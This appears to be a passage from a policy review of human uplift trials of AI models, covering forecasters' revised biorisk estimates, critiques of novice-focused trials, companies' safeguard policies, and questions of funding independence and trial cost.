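The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time. The median among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower and also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

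This is the best record of people changing their minds because of an uplift trial, but the trial may not account for all of the change. The respondents also saw each other's forecasts, and people whose forecasts are far from the group's often move towards it. The respondents' estimates became much closer together, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of greater consensus, though a group can agree more closely without being more accurate.

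The revision was small partly because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill. A deliberate outbreak also requires intent, materials and the release of the pathogen, and chatbots have little to do with accidents in professional laboratories. The forecasters made much larger cuts to their estimates of the chance that novices could produce a live virus from start to finish.

The forecasters also predicted the results if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The 2030 figure is lower than the 12% they had originally expected from novices without AI in 2025. That could be an overcorrection, since a trial with nine successes is weak evidence of what models will do five years later. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term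 expectations.

### The 2025 forecast of pandemic risk

In an earlier FRI study, the experts made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. Luca Righetti later helped run the laboratory trial, and Bridget Williams worked on both forecasting studies.

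Participants gave their estimate for 2028, then revised it for each of 13 capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown AI to have that capability. The later survey used the same method with imagined results for a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial, and got similar answers.

| Study | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, experts | None | 0.3% |
| 2025, experts | AI matches a top team on a virology test | 1.5% |
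| 2025, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025, experts | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later survey | 5% of novices succeed at the core tasks | 0.3% |
| Later survey | 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| Later survey | 50% succeed | 1.3% |

The safeguards were AI companies' measures against jailbreaking and a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). No trial has tested that estimate.

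If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably also have improved quickly at many other things. The experts may have raised their estimates partly for that reason, so a forecast of this kind does not isolate the effect of the capability it assumes.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants had not expected a model to match the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 met this condition by April 2025, within months of the survey. Zhang and colleagues later gave the same test to novices.

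By the 2025 experts' reasoning, forecasters' estimates should then have risen towards 1.5%. But in the later survey, which FRI ran after o3's result, the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this does not prove that anybody changed their mind. It does suggest that people took a high score less seriously once a model had achieved it, even before they knew the laboratory result. The laboratory trial later gave them a reason to do so, since its participants used o3, among other models.

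*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* links test results to risk more cautiously. It uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. The estimate assumes that AI increases the share of science and technology undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that a study of attack planning finds a significant effect. The laboratory trial did not meet the first condition, since even the top of its interval is about seven points and its tasks were easier than making influenza.

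### Is novice uplift the wrong measure?

Some critics of the laboratory trial accept its result but object to its focus on novices. They argue that experts benefit from a better model before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. They expect that by the time novices can build a virus with AI, people with some training will have had the same help for years. A safety threshold that depends on novices succeeding would therefore trigger too late.

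The critics also cite history. People with graduate degrees worked on weapons for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The critics worry most about people who have some relevant training but lack a particular piece of knowledge or are stuck at one step, and AI is well suited to helping such people.

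One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a virus if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of 200,000 biology PhDs. If AI raised the novices' chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 0.3 expected successful attackers (300 × 0.001). Raising the PhDs' chance by 50 points would add only 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5).

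This reply depends on AI giving novices at least a small chance of completing the whole process. If AI raises their chance by only 0.01 points, it adds 0.03 expected attackers, and the experts matter more. The laboratory trial supports a low figure, because only about 6% of participants finished the core tasks, even with a supplied laboratory, simplified steps and a harmless virus. The calculation also assumes that trained biologists are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause a massacre, and that an expert's attack would do no more damage than a novice's.

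The critics have less support for their assumption that experts always gain first. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more than students, but the biologists used a less restricted model. In Merali's study, slower translators gained more from larger models than faster translators did. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists, so neither side has direct evidence.

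Such a trial is possible, though difficult. Experts differ much more from each other than beginners do, so two small groups of them could be badly matched. Each expert could instead do one task with AI and a similar one without it, and half of them would start with AI. As in METR's developer trials, the trial would then mostly compare each person's results with AI to the same person's results without it.

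Righetti agrees that the trial addressed only one threat directly, and in his post for METR he calls for pilot studies of experts to start now. He still thinks the novice result is informative about other threats, because models that score well on one biology benchmark tend to score well on others. But that argument concerns the models' own abilities, and the trial had just shown that these can reveal little about how well people perform when using the models.

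### What changed in companies' safeguards

The laboratory trial contributed to a change in Anthropic's policy. However, no company appears to have tightened or loosened a particular safeguard because of it, and no government appears to have changed a rule.

On February 24, 2026, six days after the trial's paper came out, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that links its models' capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low, but that passing did not show the risks were high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported the laboratory trial to get better evidence, but it judged that the results "remain ambiguous", especially because more powerful models come out before such studies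 finish.

This ambiguity was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for restructuring the policy. The others were a political climate opposed to regulation and safeguards at higher levels that one company could hardly provide alone. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry. It also adds public but non-binding safety goals and regular risk reports. The trial was therefore a minor part of the reasoning, and the policy might well have changed without it.

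Anthropic's complaint about timing matters more for null results than for positive ones. If a trial finds that last year's model helps novices a great deal, this year's model probably does too, and the company should act. A null result for last year's model gives much less reassurance about this year's. A slow trial can therefore justify stronger safeguards, but it gives companies little reason to relax them.

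Anthropic did not relax its ASL-3 protections, which date from May 2025, the month before the laboratory trial began. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, kept them for the company's most capable models. The report's table of evidence on biological weapons includes Anthropic's own planning trial but not the laboratory trial. It reuses the planning result for Claude Opus 4 because the company had not repeated that trial with Opus 4.6.

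Anthropic reserves its more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, to decide whether they can have lighter safeguards. It applies stricter protections to its strongest models based on automated tests. Trials with people are therefore unlikely to show how dangerous its best models are, although that was a main reason for inventing such trials.

The *Risk Report* still describes "significant uncertainty" about the danger of Opus 4 and later models. Anthropic says this is partly because experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. The laboratory trial could have narrowed that disagreement, but Rodriguez and colleagues later traced many of the cloning failures to wrong choices of materials and methods rather than poor manual skill.

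### How people used the 19% figure

METR's first developer trial became well known outside the field, and people used its result in several ways. When someone quotes only the number, readers can easily miss Becker and colleagues' warning that their developers did not represent most software work.

Hong and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that benchmarks can mislead. In the introduction to their laboratory study, they group it with trials of education and political persuasion as experiments whose results are often surprising compared with tests of models alone. The trial supports this point well because it compared forecasts and benchmark scores with what happened when people did the work.

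The figure gives sceptics of AI coding tools evidence against the claim that AI speeds up all programming, but it does not show that AI slows programmers down in general.

The trial also matters for forecasts of AI timelines, because many assume that AI will speed up its own development. The machine-learning experts in METR's survey expected AI to cut coding time by 38%. If coding takes up half of a research project, that would shorten the project by 19%. If coding took 19% longer instead, as it did in the trial, the project would take almost 10% longer. A forecaster who had assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025 should have lowered their estimate of the speedup. The trial doesn't show how soon better tools would reverse the effect, which matters more for a forecast of the next decade.

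METR's change of view is the best documented. By February 2026 it believed that AI was probably speeding developers up, partly because of newer tools. It could therefore change its view without deciding that its first result had been wrong.

Responses from people outside METR are mostly commentary, which is weaker evidence of a change of mind. Bowley accepted that coding had probably become faster and moved his doubts to what happens after the code is written. He cited a report by CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, and summarised it as showing faster coding but less code reaching users and more instability. He thinks only the small share of teams with strong engineering practices benefit overall. He does not say he previously thought otherwise, so his post does not show a change of mind.

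He also doubted that anyone could still design a practical controlled experiment, since everyone now uses AI. METR's later pilot avoided this problem by comparing two models, but his doubt still applies to the original comparison of working with and without AI.

### Experts overestimated AI in both trials

Researchers collected expert forecasts before the results of the laboratory trial and the first developer trial, and the typical expert expected too much from AI in both. In METR's developer trial, experts forecast that AI would cut completion time by more than a third, but the measured time rose by 19%. In the laboratory trial, the median forecast of the AI arm's success rate was about five times the actual rate.

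The experts could not have found these errors by looking at benchmarks, because the models did have the abilities that the scores suggested. FRI's 2025 participants underestimated how fast models would improve, expecting them to take years longer than they did to match top virologists. The laboratory trial's forecasters overestimated how much novices would benefit from using the models.

Two trials are too few to show a general bias in forecasts about AI, and overestimates are common in other fields. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 predictions for 100 research projects posted on a forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024. Among the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Forecasts may therefore help funders choose AI trials, even when they are a poor guide to the size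 of the effect.

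## Does independent funding make a trial more credible?

Forecasters lowered their estimates of biological risk after a trial partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI companies whose models the trial tested. It is reasonable to ask how much the Forum could have influenced the result. Companies can also influence a trial by supplying the models, advising on the design or delaying publication, and people can have a stake in the result without funding the trial. Most of the trials are independent in some of these respects but not in others.

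### Five parts of independence

"Outside" in this table means no AI developer had the role, and "company" means a developer had it. "Mixed" means developers, or firms that sell to them, had a share in it. In the models column, "outside" means researchers could buy access without special permission. The grades are judgements based on what the researchers disclosed.

| Trial | Money | Models | Design | Control of publication | Who would welcome which result |
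|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning, RAND | Outside | Unclear | Outside | Outside | Donors worried about AI: a large effect |
| Replication games | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | No obvious interest |
| Merali's trials | Outside | Unclear | Outside | Outside | No obvious interest |
| METR's developer trials | Outside | Mixed | Outside | Outside | METR, which warns about AI: a large speedup |
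| Laboratory biology, Active Site | Mixed | Company | Mixed | Mixed | AI companies: a small effect. Biosecurity funders: a large one |
| Biology at the computer, Scale AI and SecureBio | Mixed | Outside | Mixed | Mixed | Both: a reason for more testing |
| Los Alamos pilot | Outside | Company | Mixed | Unclear | OpenAI: a small effect |
| Threat planning, OpenAI | Company | Company | Company | Company | OpenAI: a small effect |
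| Weapon planning, Anthropic | Company | Company | Company | Company | Anthropic: a small effect |
| Copilot experiment, GitHub | Company | Company | Company | Company | GitHub: a large gain |

Independence removes some sources of bias but does not make a trial well designed. The replication games, for example, get the best grades, but their main task was too easy to show much uplift.

The last column is often the most useful, because a result is easier to believe when it goes against its publisher's interests. METR ran its first developer trial because it worried that AI might speed up AI research, and it reported a slowdown. Anthropic reported a score for Claude Opus 4 that gave it a reason to restrict its product. But GitHub reported a large gain from a tool it sells, and OpenAI reported at most a mild effect on a danger it would otherwise have had to guard against. The GitHub and OpenAI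 results may still be right, but they need more outside checking.

### Who could influence the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial had three funders, and neither the paper nor Righetti's account of the costs gives each one's share. The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF*, 13 days before the first session, that it was funding the study with Sentinel Bio. It did not mention the third funder, the Packard Foundation, which may have joined later.

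Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. Advice from companies with a stake in the outcome could have tilted the trial towards a null result, but several design choices favoured AI, such as switching off the safety classifiers and training everyone to use the models. The demanding endpoint did make an effect hard to detect, which suits the companies. But the team chose its sample size after pilot simulations that predicted far more successes than occurred, so the low statistical power looks unintentional.

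Publication is the more serious concern. A ten-person advisory board assessed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board, so the forum's announcement was not quite accurate in calling it "independent". Those two members could not outvote the other eight, but Hong and colleagues do not explain how the board made decisions, so it is unclear whether one member could have blocked the paper.

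The board existed because a detailed account of how AI helps novices make a virus could help an attacker. That concern applies much more to a large effect than to a null result. Suppose ten trials take place, and five find a dangerous effect. If their boards release all five null results but only two of the others, readers will see a dangerous effect in two of seven trials (29%) instead of half, even if every published paper is honest.

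Active Site's trial had some protection against this. The forum had announced it, and the team had publicly registered its hypotheses, so outsiders would have noticed if no result had appeared and could have asked about it.

The paper's authors declare no competing interests, but Righetti, one of its two senior authors, works at METR, which receives free tokens from companies whose models the trial tested. This probably did not affect the trial, since the scorers did not know which arm a sample came from, though a fuller declaration would have mentioned it.

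Active Site has since run a second novice study or is close to finishing one. MATS's *Active Site*, which advertises research places with the organisation through a training programme, describes a "rich dataset" expected from a 2026 study but does not name the funder.

### Where Sentinel Bio's money comes from

Sentinel Bio does not appear to publish a list of its donors. MATS's *Janika Schmitt*, a profile of a Sentinel programme officer, describes the organisation as a philanthropic fund focused on biotechnology governance. For at least one grant, Sentinel advised an "external donor" to give $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, which summarises the grant record but does not name the donor.

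Readers therefore cannot tell from the public record who ultimately paid for Sentinel's share of the laboratory trial. The donors' identity matters because they might own shares in AI companies or fund groups that campaign for stricter rules. Neither would prove bias, but readers would need to know about such interests to take them into account.

### METR's free tokens

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. It does not put a value on the tokens. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. It has also received a donation from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

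In an older fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of AI companies.

Free tokens could make METR reluctant to annoy the companies that supply them. The risk is greatest when METR needs a company's permission, for example to test an unreleased model or read internal data, as in its October 2026 review of Anthropic. It was much smaller in the first developer trial, because the developers used Cursor, a product anyone could buy, and no AI company could have stopped the trial by withdrawing access. METR also published a result unflattering to Anthropic, whose models the developers mostly used. If METR published the value of the tokens each year, readers could judge how dependent it has become.

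Hiring is another link to the companies. METR wrote in the fundraising post that it has to compete with them for researchers, and some researchers leave trial work to join them. Calvin Zhang, the first author of the computer-based biology trial, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. His paper came out in February and criticised AI companies' safeguards, so there is no sign that he softened it. But researchers in a small field know that the companies they test may later hire them.

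### When worried funders pay to measure the worry

Philanthropies that fund AI safety usually do so because they think AI is dangerous, which can create a bias opposite to the companies'. An organisation that measures a risk may lose its income if the risk turns out to be small. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended $1,420,937 over three years for SecureBio's research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. SecureBio then helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, helped run the computer-based trial and re-examined the records of the laboratory trial.

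Despite their funders' worries about AI, RAND, Active Site and METR all published null or negative results that made AI look less powerful than many people had feared. RAND even overstated its null result, which is the opposite of what we would expect if funders' worries had biased the report.

Bias is more likely to enter later, when researchers interpret the results. After a null result, they can always reply that newer models are better. Active Site called its trial a snapshot of mid-2025, METR later judged that newer tools probably did speed developers up, and Rodriguez and colleagues thought that newer models could help novices more. Each point is reasonable and may well be true, but if researchers can say this after every null result, no trial can lower anyone's estimate of the risk for long. In a post for METR, Righetti urges the field to spend less time proving that today's models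 are safe and more time working out how to recognise dangerous ones, which is a sensible priority for someone who already expects dangerous models to arrive.

Funders could guard against this by stating, before a trial starts, which result would make them spend less on the subject. The forecasting surveys around the laboratory trial came close to this, because respondents estimated how much risk they would expect after each of several possible results. None of the funders appears to have made a similar commitment about its budget.

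Some of these donors also have money in AI companies. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz as investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz co-founded Good Ventures, which paid for the replication games and Merali's trials, and has reportedly since moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, supports METR. An investor would gain from reassuring results, while a donor who fears AI might expect alarming ones, so it is hard to say which way someone who is both would lean.

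The groups also overlap. Ajeya Cotra, who launched Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, now works at METR. The Packard Foundation supports METR and also paid for the laboratory trial. Two of the four people who re-examined that trial's records appear in the original paper's acknowledgements. Colleagues who share funders and assumptions are less likely than strangers to notice each other's mistakes, even when everyone is honest.

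### What a trial costs and who can afford one

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 per participant. The other trials were far cheaper, although their known costs are incomplete.

| Trial | Known cost | People | Cost per person | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | $1.9 million | 153 | $12,400 | Nothing known |
| METR's first developer trial | About $74,000 in pay for working time | 16 | $4,600 | Staff and analysis |
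| Biology at the computer | At most about $88,000 in pay | 57 | $1,500 | Staff, and the cost of writing the tests |
| Replication games | $174,112 from Open Philanthropy | 288 | $600 | Money from the Sloan Foundation and universities |
| Merali's two trials | $54,650 | Over 800 | Under $70 | Any other funding |

The laboratory trial was expensive largely because it was long. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or 148 hours. The trial cost about $84 per participant-hour, including the laboratory and staff, while METR paid its developers $150 an hour before any other costs.

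The laboratory trial cost less in total than LAB-Bench ($2.9 million) and more than the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million), the two benchmarks Righetti compared it with. Each of the virology test's 322 questions cost about $1,240, but developers can reuse them.

A trial large enough to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success would have cost much more. It would have needed about 880 people, which comes to $10.9 million at $12,400 each. If half the original budget went to fixed costs, such as designing the tasks, the larger trial would have cost about $6.4 million. That is still more than three times the total Open Philanthropy granted under its 2023 call on AI's impacts.

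The expense would be small for AI companies. Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, so on average it spent $1.9 million in less than an hour and a half. Small charities can still pay for computer-based trials that last a few hours. Long laboratory trials are realistic only for large foundations, governments and AI companies, unless several funders share the cost.

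Active Site hopes to make some of this testing cheaper. It offers a project through MATS to simulate a laboratory study, based on what real participants did. The simulation could run quickly on each new model, but it would have to predict how people behave with a model they have never used, so it would still need regular trials to check it.

### The case for company trials

Companies can test a model before anyone else has it, which is when the result is most useful. Anthropic published the result of its planning trial when it released the model. Active Site's paper came out almost six months after the last laboratory session, when newer models were already on sale.

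A company can also remove its own safeguards, as OpenAI did for its biologists. Outsiders can sometimes get similar access, as Active Site did, but only if the companies agree. A company could refuse researchers whose earlier work it disliked, and the refusal might not become public.

One argument against company trials is that outsiders don't know how many a company has run, so they can't tell whether the published ones are typical. The company also sets the threshold, picks the contractors and has a release date to meet, and the staff who run the trial may be under pressure not to delay the release.

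Company trials have also been small, which makes reassuring results more likely. If AI doubled novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with ten people in each arm would have only about a 26% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit, even with a one-sided test. With 100 people in each arm, the chance would be about 94%. A company that ran the smaller trial could therefore report no significant effect about three times in four without hiding or changing any data.

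Companies could fix much of this while still paying for the trials. They could announce each trial before it starts, let outsiders choose the sample size and the main outcome, and give the raw records to researchers they don't employ. In the laboratory trial, for example, Rodriguez and colleagues could recount the cloning mistakes only because they had the participants' chat logs and notebooks.

### What medicine's experience shows

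Medical researchers have studied the effect of industry funding for decades. A Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined earlier comparisons of studies of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their methods were no worse by the usual standards, and they reported adequate blinding more often. The bias therefore probably came from other sources, such as the sponsor's choice of comparison treatment and of which results to publish.

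*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the drug companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as unsuccessful. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had worked, while the FDA considered 51% positive.

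The record of drug trials is a good guide to productivity trials, because a company that sells a coding assistant wants a large effect just as a drug company does. It is a poorer guide to trials of dangerous capabilities.

First, an AI company testing for danger has the opposite incentive to a drug company. A drug company needs enough patients to show that its drug works, so a small or careless trial usually hurts the company. An AI company that hopes to find no danger can get that result from a small sample, an easy task or participants who don't know how to use the model. Checks on how carefully a company ran its trial would miss a trial that was too small to find anything. Requiring the company to show that its trial could have detected a dangerous effect would be safer.

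Second, no regulator keeps an archive of unpublished uplift trials. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had to send the results to the FDA. Some uplift trials would also have to stay secret for good reasons.

So far, company-funded trials have not consistently found less danger than charity-funded ones. In biology, two of the largest measured uplifts come from Anthropic and Scale AI, while RAND and Active Site, both funded by charitable money, found no significant effect. The kind of task explains this better than the funding does, because both companies tested people on written or computer-based work. A company might benefit from a finding of danger, since it suggests a powerful product and supports rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. This incentive is plausible, but nothing in these trials shows that it influenced anyone.

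### Pooled funds and government institutes

Righetti also suggests that AI companies could pay for regular trials jointly, or that government institutes could fund them. Joint funding by companies already exists on a small scale. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million that started in October 2023, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from charities and individual donors including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. The fund has since made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists studies of people working with AI, including one at Morgan State University that compares cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

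Pooling stops any single company from controlling a trial of its own model, and it spreads the cost. It does not help when all the companies want the same result, as they probably do when the question is whether AI needs tighter rules. An outside administrator can reduce that problem. The Meridian Institute used to administer the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum at the time described the fund as independently administered. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the forum, which is the companies' own association, took over the management. A new outside administrator with the power to publish without the companies' consent would make the fund's trials much more credible. The fund is also too small, since its full $10 million would pay for only five trials like Active Site's.

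Governments have more money and can keep dangerous details secret without letting a company decide what to withhold. In October 2026 the UK government promised its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million (about $160 million), according to CNA. That would pay for more than 80 trials the size of Active Site's, though the institute has many other tasks. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models.

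But governments have their own interests. They want investment from AI companies, and they can classify results that embarrass them. Staff also move between governments and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, was previously the British prime minister's AI adviser.

The same UK package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as model credits. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's announcement, says the lab will be an independent non-profit and that the government also wants philanthropic money for it. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments, and the announcement does not mention uplift trials. If the lab did run them, it would be testing models from companies that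 had supplied up to two thirds of its initial resources.
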